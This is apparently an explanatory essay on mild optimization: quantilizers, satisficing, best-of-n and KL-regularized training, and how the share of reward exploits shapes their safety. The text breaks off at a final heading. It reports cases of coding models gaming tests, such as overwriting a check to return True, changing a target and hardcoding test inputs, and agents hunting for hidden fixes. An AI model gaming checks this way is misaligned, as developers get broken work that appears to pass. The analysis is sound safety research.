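# Mild optimization and the density of reward exploits

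## What mild optimization is and why the share of exploits matters

Mild optimization is a way to get better results from an AI system without searching for the highest score it can reach. The designer starts with an ordinary source of solutions, such as the unselected outputs of a language model, and shifts it towards higher scores by a limited amount. The shift is limited because scores contain errors. A modest push towards high scores tends to select better work, but an exhaustive search can end on a solution that scores highly because of a mistake in the scoring.

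Taylor et al. (2016) described the problem for hypothetical, very capable systems in a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In one example, an operator asks for 1,000 paperclips, and the system spends all its resources making sure it made 1,000. They wanted systems that "try as hard as necessary but no harder", and noted that many existing systems are mild only because they lack capability, which offers no protection once they improve. The wiki entry *Mild optimization* on GreaterWrong lists about a dozen other names for the idea, including "soft optimization" and "regularized optimization". It also distinguishes mildness from low impact. A system that minimizes its side effects may still optimize as hard for that goal as for any other, and so exploit a subtle flaw in the impact measure.

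Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, made an early formal proposal for mild optimization. The announcement, MIRI's *New paper* (2015), illustrates the danger with a system that tries to make money on the stock market without accounting for whether it causes a crash. Language models now raise the same problem in everyday work, because developers routinely train them on test results and automated judgments, or use these to choose among their outputs. The safety of limited optimization depends largely on how many of the high-scoring solutions are good and how many only exploit errors in the score.

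### One task, two rewards

Suppose a developer asks a coding model for a small SQL database and grades the result with an automated test suite. The share of tests that pass is the *proxy reward*, the score the developer uses to select programs or train the model. The *true reward* is how well the program does what the developer cares about, which here is whether the database works.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference with 30 programming tasks. Each task has one set of tests that the coding agent can see and another that is hidden. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check SELECT, JOIN and GROUP BY separately, while the hidden tests combine them in single queries, as users would. The written specification requires these combinations, so a correct program passes both sets. Every frontier agent tested came close to full marks on the visible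 tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. For the compiler task, one agent wrote a 2,900-line hash table that stored the test inputs.

A solution like that, with a high proxy reward and a low true reward, is an *exploit*. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which exploits are defined exactly. The model receives some numbers and a target, and must write an arithmetic expression that reaches the target and uses each number once. It can edit both the solution file and the test file. The proxy reward is 1 if the test file returns True. The true reward is 1 only if the expression solves the original problem, so an exploit is any attempt with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One trained model learned to overwrite the check so that it always returned True, and another changed the target to a number it could reach.

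The definition of an exploit does not depend on intent. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) distinguishes wrong solutions that pass because the tests are incomplete from reward hacking, in which an agent actively seeks the answer, for instance by fetching the original fix from the internet. Selection on test results alone treats the two alike, and the word "exploit" covers both.

A model given the same task many times produces different programs, some more often than others. The *base distribution* is the spread of these programs before any selection or training on the score.

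### Why the top score favours errors

If a judge marks ten equally good programs and the marks scatter by a few points, the top program ranks first only because of the judge's error. With a hundred programs, the largest error is probably bigger. Real programs differ in quality, so a high mark is some evidence that a program is good, but also that the judge overrated it. Economists call this the winner's curse. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, explain it through auctions, where the highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated the item and so overpays. They show that under such selection true reward can rise at first and then fall.

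Errors in a score are harmful only when they raise some bad solutions relative to good ones. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a score that is too high by the same constant for every solution still ranks them correctly, so the top-scoring solution is still the best one.

### Four ways of reweighting a base distribution

Four methods of mild optimization recur in the literature.

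- A *quantilizer* draws at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by proxy reward.
- A *satisficer* accepts any solution whose proxy reward passes a fixed threshold.
- *Best-of-n* draws n samples and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.
- *KL-regularized reinforcement learning* trains the model itself to earn more proxy reward, and subtracts a penalty that grows with its distance from the base model.

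For all their differences, these methods have a common form. If the satisficer simply draws from the base distribution until something passes, and if the training reaches its theoretical optimum, each method multiplies the base probability of every solution by some factor:

new probability = base probability × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is a solution's probability after optimization divided by its probability before. For a quantilizer, it is 1/q inside the top fraction q and zero outside. Carey (2019) notes in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that no solution therefore becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was. For a satisficer, the ratio is one divided by the base probability of passing for solutions that pass, and zero for those that fail. In best-of-n, it rises with a solution's rank. In the ideal form of KL-regularized training,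 it is proportional to exp(λr), where r is the proxy reward and λ sets the strength of optimization.

A solution with zero base probability therefore stays at zero. Because the factor depends only on the proxy reward, it is the same for a good solution and an exploit with equal scores, as long as ties are broken at random.

To measure how far the distribution as a whole has moved, researchers use the *KL divergence*. It is the average of the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, with the average taken under the new distribution, and its unit is the nat. Consider just two outcomes, exploit and everything else, with base probabilities of 0.1% and 99.9%. Suppose training raises the exploits to 10%. Their likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.001 = 100, and for everything else it is 0.90/0.999 ≈ 0.90. The divergence is

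0.10 × ln 100 + 0.90 × ln 0.90 ≈ 0.46 − 0.09 = 0.37 nats.

The share of exploits can therefore rise a hundredfold with only a small divergence, because exploits still make up only a tenth of the new distribution. The same 0.37 nats would be enough to raise the share of a class of solutions from 10% to about 43%. Wahi derives a general limit from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory. If the difference between proxy and true reward varies over a range of width M, optimization can change the average difference by at most M√(KL/2). For the share of exploits, M is 1, so 0.37 nats would allow a rise of 43 percentage points, compared with the actual rise of 9.9 points in the example.

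### Exploit density and the good-to-exploit ratio

*Exploit density* is the probability that one draw from the base distribution is an exploit. It varies widely in real systems. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, looked for 14 families of degenerate answers, such as a lone curly bracket, that language-model judges sometimes accept as correct solutions to mathematics problems. A small model produced such an answer in 19 of 174,760 responses, about 0.01%. No judge accepts all of these answers, so the density of exploits from these families was even lower.

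Exploits are more common where a task leaves more room for them. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions to their arithmetic task from OpenAI's o4-mini model and kept those that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were exploits. o4-mini cheated when it could not find a correct answer, and recent coding models also try to cheat more often on harder tasks. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, ran such models on 20 hard tasks from the Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM projects, in a sandbox that contained no copy of the fix. Nearly every model still searched for one in the repository's history, in its raw storage or across the disk, but such attempts were rare on easy problems. Because the searches could not succeed, they show an inclination to exploit rather than a density of exploits. They also show that a single figure for a model, averaged over easy and hard tasks, can mislead.

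Density measures only how common exploits are, but a designer who selects on a score also needs to know how common good solutions are. The *good-to-exploit ratio* at a given threshold is the probability of good solutions divided by that of exploits, among draws that score above the threshold. In the data from o4-mini it was 98.8 to 1.2, or about 82 to 1. The Qwen Team found that 40.22% of its model's runs on three versions of a software-engineering benchmark passed the tests cleanly and 28.57% passed through some form of hacking, a ratio of about 1.4 to 1 if every clean pass counts as good. After the team added a check on task quality and monitored the agent's behaviour, the figures were 60.53% and 0.56%, or about 108 to 1. These runs came from trained models, so the numbers describe a distribution that optimization had already shifted.

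### A numerical example

To compare the methods on the same numbers, suppose that 10% of a model's unselected solutions to a task are good, 0.1% are exploits and 89.9% are poor. A good solution has a true reward of 1, and any other solution has a true reward of 0. The scoring has two variants.

| Class | Base probability | True reward | Score, variant A | Score, variant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 0.1% | 0 | pass (1) | 1.0 |
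| Good | 10% | 1 | pass (1) | 0.9 |
| Poor | 89.9% | 0 | fail (0) | 0 |

Without optimization the average true reward is 0.10, and the exploit density is 0.1% in both variants.

Variant A is a plain pass-or-fail test. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) traces this kind of defect to information lost in scoring, which can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same mark. Among solutions that pass, good ones outnumber exploits 100 to 1. Selecting a passing solution at random multiplies the probability of both classes by 1/0.101 ≈ 9.9, which brings good solutions to 99.0%, exploits to 0.99% and the average true reward to 0.99. The KL divergence is ln 9.9 ≈ 2.3 nats. Optimizing the score further changes nothing, because a pass is the highest score.

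In variant B, the outcome depends on how strongly the designer optimizes. A threshold between 0 and 0.9 still admits the good solutions, and the ratio of good solutions to exploits is again 100 to 1. Above 0.9, only exploits remain, so the ratio drops to zero. A search that always maximizes the proxy reward returns only exploits, with a proxy reward of 1.0 and a true reward of 0. The likelihood ratio of the exploits is then 1,000, and the divergence is about 6.9 nats.

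The same exploit density of 0.1% is nearly harmless in one case and disastrous in the other because of how the exploits rank. If the exploits in variant B had scored 0.8, below the good solutions, stronger optimization would have eliminated them.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) makes the same separation for systems that screen outputs with a safety filter and then keep the one with the highest reward score. *Contamination* is the amount of unsafe output that gets through the filter, and *amplification* occurs when that output outranks the safe candidates. The paper's bounds depend on the amounts of safe and unsafe output that score above each reward threshold, which are in effect the two halves of the good-to-exploit ratio. If the reward scores of unsafe outputs have the heavier upper tail, the probability of selecting an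 unsafe output approaches 1 as the number of samples grows, however rare such outputs were at first.

The *size* of the scores also matters, but only for some methods. Quantilizers and best-of-n use only the order of the scores, so an exploit that scores 2.0 in variant B is no worse for them than one that scores 1.0. Under the exponential weights of KL-regularized training, the odds of an exploit against a good solution grow by a factor of exp(0.1λ) in variant B, because the scores differ by 0.1. Exploits start out 100 times less likely than good solutions and become equally likely at λ ≈ 46. If they scored 2.0, this would happen at λ ≈ 4.2, less than a tenth of the pressure.

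The remaining factor is *severity*, the damage that one exploit does. In the example, an exploit is worth nothing, like any other failed attempt. Suppose instead that it corrupts the user's data and does as much harm as 1,000 good solutions do good. The expected harm per draw is density times severity, or 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, which outweighs the 0.10 that good solutions contribute. An average draw then has a net loss of 0.9, and selecting on passing in variant A increases that loss to 8.9. Selection breaks even when severity equals the ratio of good solutions to exploits. At 100 to 1, selecting a passing solution has positive expected value as long as an exploit does less than 100 times as much harm as a good solution does good.

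Carey's formal treatment assumes a limit on this product, the expected hidden loss of the base distribution, without separate assumptions about how often losses occur or how large they are. A designer who does not know where the loss lies has reason to avoid large likelihood ratios anywhere because, as Carey explains in the forum essay *When to use quantilization*, an adversary could place all of the loss on whichever action a method favours most. For the same reason, Carey finds limited selection most useful where fairly common actions are much better than the average, like the 10% of good solutions in the example.

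### Where the scoring defect lies

The two variants differ in the scores of a rare exploit. An exploit can also be a model's most common output, and then different methods do badly. Wahi compares three ways a designer can optimize a language-model system: training its weights, selecting among its outputs, and revising a prompt that stays in use. The comparison uses five possible outputs and two faulty scores.

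| Output | Base probability | True reward | Score with rare errors | Score with a common error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The base distribution has an average true reward of about 0.31. Exponential reweighting represents training the weights, and best-of-n represents selection. For prompts, Wahi uses a much more restricted rule that can shift probability only along a single fixed direction and by a limited amount.

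Mild optimization protects against scoring errors on rare outputs but does little against an error on a common one. Under the score with rare errors, reweighting raises true reward to about 0.67, but true reward falls to 0.40 at the strongest setting as d and e become dominant. Best-of-n peaks at 0.68 with eight candidates, then declines towards 0.10, the true reward of output e. The restricted rule ends at 0.60 because it can't concentrate on e. Under the score with a common error, this restriction doesn't help. Output a already makes up half of the base distribution, so a small shift is enough to make it dominant, and true reward drops to 0.04 while the score is 0.87. True reward also falls from the first step under the two more flexible methods.

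A smaller example of Wahi's shows why KL divergence alone cannot rank methods by risk. Three worthless outputs each start with probability one third, and the score wrongly rewards only the second. A method that changes the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 has a KL divergence of 0.28 nats from the starting distribution, yet it cuts the rate of the exploit from 33% to 15%. Another method diverges by only 0.013 nats but favours the second output, which raises the rate from 33% to 40%.

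These calculations use invented distributions, and the restricted rule only loosely represents real prompts, so they do not show how often either kind of error occurs in practice. Wahi does report one case from a production system, in which a revised prompt adopted vocabulary that an automated judge scored higher. The pass rate for explanation quality rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same.

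## Quantilizers: choosing at random from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor introduced quantilizers in a 2016 paper and proved that drawing at random from the top fraction q limits the expected harm from errors in the score, whichever actions are scored wrongly. The limit is a multiple of the expected harm from sampling the base distribution, so it is useful only if exploits are rare in that distribution.

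### The definition and the bound

Solutions in the top fraction keep their relative probabilities from the base distribution. At q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it turns into a maximizer that searches only among solutions the base distribution can produce. If the cut-off falls inside a group of solutions with equal scores, they share the remaining probability in proportion to their base probabilities.

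GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Quantilization* describes the method as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. However, a basic version is easy to implement with a language model. To build a 5% quantilizer, a developer samples some outputs, estimates the cutoff score for the top 5%, and then draws new outputs until one exceeds it, which takes 20 draws on average. Best-of-n sampling with n = 20 has a roughly similar effect.

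Taylor's bound follows from the cap of 1/q on the likelihood ratio. Let B(a) be the base probability of solution a, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) some cost that the score leaves out. If the cost is never negative, then

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (B(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × Σ B(a) c(a).

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most the base distribution's expected hidden cost divided by q. In MIRI's examples, this limit is 10 times the base distribution's expected hidden cost when choosing from the top 10%, and 100 times when choosing from the top 1%.

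The harm can be anything the designer forgot to account for. MIRI's example is a system that lowers cancer rates by increasing the rate of some other fatal illness. If such plans are very rare in the base distribution, the quantilizer will rarely choose one, however well it scores. The same holds for plans to build a second system that maximizes the score without restraint. If one base solution in a million is such a plan, a 5% quantilizer has at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of choosing one on each draw.

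### The running example

In variant B of the running example, the 0.1% of solutions that are exploits score just above the 10% that are good. As q shrinks, the exploits' share of the top fraction therefore grows by the full factor of 1/q, until only exploits are left at q = 0.1%.

| q | Share of exploits | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
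| 100% | 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 10.1% | 0.99% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 2% | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.91 | 0.90 | none |
| 0.2% | 50% | 0.95 | 0.50 | none |
| 0.1% | 100% | 1.00 | 0 | none |

As q falls from 10.1% to 0.1%, the proxy reward rises from 0.90 to 1.00 while the true reward drops from 0.99 to zero. A developer who picks 5% instead of the ideal 10.1% loses only 0.01 of true reward, but one who picks 0.2% gets an exploit half the time.

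In variant A, the pass-or-fail test, lowering q below 10.1% does no further damage as long as the developer breaks ties at random. If the developer instead ranked passing programs by length, shortest first, and the exploits were short, a 0.1% quantilizer would again return only exploits.

The last column of the table gives the floor on average true reward that a developer could guarantee without knowing where the errors are. Suppose a careful check of many base solutions shows that proxy and true reward differ by 0.011 on average. (In variant B, the difference is 0.1 for each good solution and 1.0 for each exploit.) This difference is a hidden cost, so its average after quantilizing is at most 0.011/q. Subtracting that bound from the average proxy reward gives the floor. At q = 10.1%, the floor is 0.90 − 0.11 = 0.79. For q of 1% or less, it is below zero and therefore uninformative.

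The developer can therefore choose the q with the highest floor. In variant B, that is q = 10.1% for any average error between 0.0001 and 0.091, so a rough estimate of the error is good enough. If the error is smaller, the score is reliable enough to maximize. If the error is larger, no q has a positive floor, and the developer should not use the model if doing nothing is worth zero. The range is wide because a large group of solutions in this example has nearly the highest score. If the score rose steadily as solutions became rarer, the best q would depend much more on the estimated error.

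### Why no other method has a better guarantee

Suppose a designer requires that expected hidden cost never exceed 1/q times its base level, for any non-negative cost function. Taylor also proved that, of all the methods that meet this requirement, the q-quantilizer earns the most proxy reward.

The proof first shows that the condition is equivalent to a cap of 1/q on every likelihood ratio. If a method made one solution more than 1/q times as probable as it was under the base distribution, an adversary could put the entire cost on that solution, and the method would exceed the limit. The second step finds the method that earns the most proxy reward under this cap. That method raises the highest-scoring solution to its maximum permitted probability, then the next one, and so on down the ranking until the probabilities add up to 1. They reach 1 when the chosen solutions have a combined base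 probability of q, so the method is the quantilizer.

The designer only has to estimate or assume how much harm solutions drawn from the base distribution cause on average. The designer does not need to know which solutions are exploits, because the condition covers every place they could be.

The argument also explains why the choice has to be random. Suppose a system always chose the same solution at the 95th percentile, which is hardly extreme. If the base distribution produces that exact program once in a million draws, choosing it every time means a likelihood ratio of a million, and the hidden harm could be a million times the base level. Carey shows that the same problem affects methods that add a bonus for imitating people to the reward and then pick the single action with the highest total. The possible harm has no limit when these methods choose from a continuum of actions, or when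 any method chooses something the base distribution never produces.

### When to cut off the very top

A worst-case guarantee does not use anything the designer knows about the errors. In variant B, a designer who knew that exploits occupy the top 0.1% of the ranking could discard that part and draw from the next 10%, where every solution is good. Several people who have worked on quantilizers have suggested such trimming, for example drawing from between the 85th and 95th percentiles instead of above the 90th.

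Trimming does not improve Taylor's guarantee. A band that contains 10% of the base distribution has a maximum likelihood ratio of 10 wherever it lies in the ranking, so the worst case for hidden cost is the same, and the proxy reward is lower. An adversary could hide the exploits in the band that remains. If the exploits in the example had scored 0.8, just below the good solutions, an ordinary 10% quantilizer would have excluded them. Discarding the top 0.1% and keeping the next 10% would have included them all, and they would have made up 1% of the draws.

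The case for trimming therefore depends on knowing how the errors are distributed. Suppose the proxy reward equals the true reward plus an independent error. If both follow a normal distribution, a higher score always means a higher expected true reward, so there is no reason to trim. If the error has a much heavier tail than the true reward, the highest scores are mostly due to large errors. Expected true reward then rises with the score up to some point and falls back towards the average beyond it. A designer who knew both distributions could calculate which score has the highest expected true reward and choose a solution with that score, instead of choosing at random.

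A less demanding version starts from a model of the designer's uncertainty and a bound on how well that model predicts the true reward of ordinary solutions. The designer then chooses the distribution over solutions that has the highest true reward in the worst case, across all reward functions consistent with the bound. When the bound concerns only the average error, this distribution is always a quantilizer. When the model also treats its estimates for the highest-scoring solutions as very noisy, the best distribution sometimes excludes those solutions. In both calculations, a small error in the assumed tail can move the best cut-off a long way, and designers have the least data about the tail.

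### A result that counts corrupt states

Taylor's bound depends on the exploits only through their average cost. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) derives a bound that depends directly on the share of exploits. Its agent moves between a finite number of states and observes a reward between 0 and 1 in each. In *corrupt* states, the observed reward differs from the true one. For example, a household robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

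No agent can do well without some limit on corruption, because the robot cannot tell a world where the shower's reward is false from one where it is real and the reward for baking cakes is false. Everitt and colleagues prove that, without such a limit, the worst-case loss of any strategy is at least half that of the worst possible strategy. Even with a limit on the number of corrupt states, an agent that maximizes observed reward can lose nearly everything, and so can a Bayesian agent that tries to correct for the corruption.

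Their alternative explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random among those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. They call it a quantilizing agent, although it fixes a threshold and not a fraction, which strictly makes it a satisficer with a uniform base distribution over states. Its *regret* is the true reward it loses per time step compared with an agent that knows where the corruption is. With the best choice of δ,

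regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

In this formula, q is the number of corrupt states, not the fraction that a quantilizer keeps, and |S| is the total number of states. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the regret is at most about 0.06. The limit rises to 0.19 at 1% and 0.53 at 10%. When few states are corrupt, the limit is roughly twice the square root of the corrupt share, so reducing that share a hundredfold reduces the limit only about tenfold.

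The derivation is short. In the worst case every corrupt state passes the threshold and has a true reward of zero, while each of the others that pass has a true reward of exactly δ. The expected true reward is then

δ × (1 − number of corrupt states / number of states that pass).

A higher δ improves the first factor but lets fewer states pass, which worsens the second. To balance them, Everitt and colleagues need to know how many states pass at each threshold, and this is where the strongest of their assumptions comes in. They assume that:

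- at most q states are corrupt;
- the agent can get from any state to any other, so it never falls into a trap;
- the agent can stay in any state it likes;
- for every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the states have a reward below δ.

The last of these requires at least half the states to have a true reward of 0.5 or more, and at least a tenth to have 0.9 or more. Everitt and colleagues think a weaker version may hold in many practical situations, because there are usually many ways to get reward. They concede that agents can typically stay in whichever state they like only in toy problems. Their more general agent doesn't need this ability, but they describe it as unsuitable for practical use, and its bound can be much weaker.

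In the running example, 90% of solutions have a true reward of zero, so the fourth assumption fails and the formula with the square root does not apply, but the expression before it still does. If every solution counts as an equally likely state, 10.1% of solutions pass a threshold of 0.9, made up of 10% good solutions and 0.1% exploits. The average true reward is then at least 0.9 × (1 − 0.1/10.1) ≈ 0.89. This calculation depends on the ratio of good solutions to exploits above the threshold. The fourth assumption only serves to guarantee that this ratio is high whenever the share of corrupt states is low.

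A small experiment by the same group shows the effect of the ratio. An agent moves on a grid with one corrupt tile, which displays a reward of 1 but is worth 0. The grid also has one, two or four good tiles worth 0.9 each, and all other tiles are worth 0.1. An agent that chose evenly among the corrupt and good tiles would average 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 in the three versions. Over 100 runs of a million steps each, and depending on the threshold, the quantilizing agent averaged 0.05 to 0.38 with one good tile, 0.50 to 0.62 with two, and 0.67 to 0.77 with four. Q-learning, a standard method for maximizing observed reward, never averaged more than 0.03.

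Results vary widely around these averages, with standard deviations of up to 0.45. The agent commits to one tile, so a single run goes either well or very badly. The guarantee covers only the average, so a designer who deploys one system once could still get a very bad result.

Everitt and colleagues also discuss a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, losing every race. The circling scored only about 20% more than winning. They expect that a quantilizer could choose from a large range of winning strategies by giving up about a fifth of the score, but they did not test this.

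### Hidden gains as well as hidden losses

Taylor's bound assumes that whatever the score leaves out can only be harmful. Carey drops this assumption and models performance as the sum of an explicit reward, which the system can see, and a hidden reward, which it cannot. Human demonstrations of the task serve as the base distribution. Their average hidden reward is at least −k, which reflects the idea that a teacher may forget to state a requirement but will usually still follow it. The best strategy depends on how positive and how negative the hidden reward can be.

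| Hidden reward | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| At most c, with no limit on losses | Quantilize | explicit reward of the quantilizer − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| At least −c, with no limit on gains | Optimize or imitate, whichever guarantee is higher | highest explicit reward − c, or explicit reward of the demonstrations − k |
| No limit in either direction | Imitate | explicit reward of the demonstrations − k |

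With c = 0, the first row is Taylor's original result. The extra term accounts for hidden gains, which can conceal losses. Suppose half of the demonstrated actions have a hidden reward of +1 and the other half −1. The average is zero, so the demonstrations look harmless. But if the harmful half has the higher explicit reward, a 50% quantilizer keeps only the harmful actions. MIRI lists this among the weaknesses Taylor identified, noting that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences.

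In the second row, the worst possible loss is c, but hidden gains can be enormous. An adversary can therefore attach a loss of c to everything a strategy favours and balance the average with a huge gain on something it neglects. Knowing that the demonstrations are good on average then doesn't help a system that departs from them, so such a system may as well take the highest explicit reward and accept the loss. A quantilizer falls between imitating the demonstrations and maximizing explicit reward, and its guarantee is worse than the better of those two.

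In the third row, the adversary can also use unlimited losses. Any strategy other than exact imitation makes some action more common than in the demonstrations and another less common. The adversary can attach an arbitrarily large loss to the first and a matching gain to the second, which leaves the demonstrations' average unchanged but makes the strategy's average arbitrarily bad.

In variant B of the running example, the hidden reward is limited on both sides, at −1 for an exploit and 0.1 for a good solution. An optimizer can guarantee only 1.0 − 1.0 = 0, while the quantilizer with q = 10.1% guarantees 0.79. Narrow tasks such as writing a database probably resemble this case, because a program that passes its tests is seldom far better than the tests indicate. For a system that acts autonomously in the world for a long time, both limits are hard to justify, and without them imitation is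 the best choice according to the theory.

### Results with human demonstrations

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, each of which had a proxy reward that a system could exploit.

- In *Mountain Car-RR*, a car between two hills should reach the finish line quickly, but the proxy rewards its position to the right. Carey used 901 recorded attempts by a person.
- In *Hopper-RR*, a one-legged robot should stay upright and move forward, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. The data were 3,835 recordings by two people, although the separate counts for the two add up to 3,735.
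- In *Video Pinball-RR*, the proxy is the game's own score, and the true reward subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it scores indefinitely. The data were 380 recordings from an existing collection.

The imitator was a neural network trained on the recordings. Each quantilizer was a network trained only on the fraction q of recordings with the highest proxy reward, for values of q between 0.5 and 0.01. For comparison, Carey trained reinforcement learning agents on the proxy.

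In all three environments, the reinforcement learning agents earned a high proxy reward but a low true reward, and the quantilizers outperformed them. In the hopper task, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly outperformed the plain imitator, while those with larger fractions hardly differed from the imitator. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The paper's abstract states that quantilization outperforms baselines, but the quantilizers consistently outperformed only the agents trained on the proxy.

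The pattern of results does not match the theory either. Only the pinball task meets the condition for the guarantee, since its hidden reward is never positive, yet quantilizing did not help there. It helped most with the hopper, which the guarantee does not cover. In the human recordings of that task, leaning forward goes along with better movement, so selecting for it picked out better examples.

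Carey suggests that the gap arose because the quantilizers had access only to samples from the base distribution and the trained networks only approximated the selected behaviour. The small amount of training data may also have played a part, since the top 1% of 380 recordings is about four games of pinball. Drawing fresh samples from a language model and keeping those above a cut-off avoids this difficulty, so the experiments are better evidence about quantilizing a fixed set of demonstrations than about selecting among a model's outputs.

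### Is it only an optimizer with a short output?

One objection is that a quantilizer is no safer than an otherwise unrestricted optimizer that can output only a few bits. In a long list of strategies drawn at random from the base distribution, one from the top fraction q will probably appear within the first few multiples of 1/q entries. An optimizer could specify that strategy's position in the list with about log₂(1/q) bits. Conversely, if the base distribution consists of random bit strings, a strategy that takes n bits to write down has a probability of about 1 in 2ⁿ, so a quantilizer with q near that value performs at least as well. Up to a constant number of bits, the two systems are equally good at achieving a goal. Safety researchers have long considered restricting an AI system's outputs and have mostly found it unsatisfactory, so on this view they should reject quantilizers too.

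The equivalence is largely correct, but how alarming it is depends on the base distribution. If the base distribution consists of random motor commands, nearly every sample is useless, and a robot would need an astronomically small q to do anything useful. The equivalent optimizer has a long output and can do a great deal of damage. If the base distribution instead comes from people who operate the robot with a joystick and succeed in making coffee half the time, a 25% quantilizer makes coffee more reliably than they do. The equivalent optimizer has only two bits with which to choose among ordinary human attempts, which gives it little power to do harm.

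The equivalence also covers only performance on the goal. An optimizer that always searches the same list always returns the same entry, so its hidden harm has no limit like the one Taylor proved. Drawing a new list each time restores such a limit.

A class of solutions with base probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits of selection to find. In the running example, good solutions take 3.3 bits and exploits take 10. A quantilizer works well when it applies an amount of selection between these two figures. The gap of 6.6 bits is the base-2 logarithm of the 100-to-1 ratio of good solutions to exploits. If exploits were as common as good solutions and scored higher, there would be no gap, and no setting of q would be both useful and safe.

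### How good the base distribution has to be

The more serious objection is that the guarantee only limits harm to a multiple of what the base distribution already does. If exploits make up 0.01% of the base distribution, a 5% quantilizer returns one at most 0.2% of the time. But in the model the Qwen Team studied, 28.57% of runs passed by some form of hacking. For a model like that, the bound permits any quantilizer with q below 28.57% to return only exploits. If exploits are severe, the bound can be too weak even when they are rarer. The data-corrupting exploits described earlier already do an average harm of 1 per draw from the base distribution, and a 5% quantilizer in variant B would raise that to 20.

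Taylor originally suggested weighting actions by how likely a person is to take them. But a very accurate model of a person may predict a single action with near certainty, leaving the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. If the model is less accurate, much of the variety among its samples comes from its mistakes. A language model trained on fiction as well as on records of what people really did may also give a distorted picture of ordinary behaviour.

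A clever system cannot fill the top fraction with thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous plan if the samples come from a separate, fixed model, because the ranking does not affect how often that model produces each kind of plan. How the designer divides up the options does matter, though. Everitt and colleagues give an example with many actions, where one leads to a good state and all the others lead to the same corrupt state. A quantilizer that chooses evenly between the two states ends up in the good one half the time, while one that chooses evenly among the actions almost always ends up in the corrupt one. Quantilizing each step of a long task separately causes a related problem, because the factor of 1/q can then apply again at every step.

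*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the assumption about the base distribution with measurements. The method starts with a policy that is known to be safe and a second one that has been optimized but not tested. It records how often the safe policy violates a constraint, then reweights those records by the likelihood ratio between the two policies to estimate how often the optimized policy would violate it. The user sets an acceptable violation rate, and the method searches upwards from cautious settings for the highest cap on the likelihood ratio that keeps the estimated rate within that limit. It enforces the cap by rejecting some of the optimized policy's outputs. In a biomolecular design task, moderate caps improved the results because fewer evaluations went to infeasible molecules.

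Like a quantilizer, this method limits how much more probable any output can become. Its cap is fitted to the task, but someone must recognize violations in the calibration data, which Taylor's bound does not require. This is harder when exploits are rare. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) describes judges that agree with the true reward on typical outputs but overrate a few rare ones, so an ordinary sample does not reveal the disagreement. With an exploit density of 0.1%, a set of 1,000 base samples contains no exploit 37% of the time. Prinster and colleagues add a conservative allowance for the next, unseen output, which keeps the cap low when the calibration sample is small.

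## Satisficing: accepting any solution that passes a threshold

A satisficer requires the same score on every task, whereas a quantilizer keeps the same fraction of the base distribution, whatever score that requires. The fraction of solutions that pass a satisficer's threshold therefore varies from task to task. On hard tasks, very few good solutions pass, so exploits can make up much of what the satisficer accepts, even if the test is very accurate.

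### Simon's "good enough"

The economist Herbert Simon doubted that people can do the calculations that economic theory requires. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he proposed that they look for an option that is good enough. One of his examples is a home seller who considers $15,000 an acceptable price. The seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller must answer each before seeing the next. A year later, Simon named this kind of choice "satisficing".

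Satisficing can save a great deal of work. Simon roughly estimated that there are 10²⁴ legal ways to play sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game. When he looked only for a clearly winning line in two middle-game positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each.

Satisficing doesn't guarantee that a satisfactory option exists, or that there is only one. If there are several, Simon's seller takes the first satisfactory offer, and the buyers determine the order in which offers arrive. A chess player with several winning moves also takes the first one found, but predicting which one requires a theory of the order in which players consider moves.

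Simon expected people to lower their standards when they find nothing satisfactory, and to raise them when good options are easy to find. In variant B of the running example, raising the standard above 0.9 would be a mistake, because only exploits score higher.

### Why a threshold does not guarantee mildness

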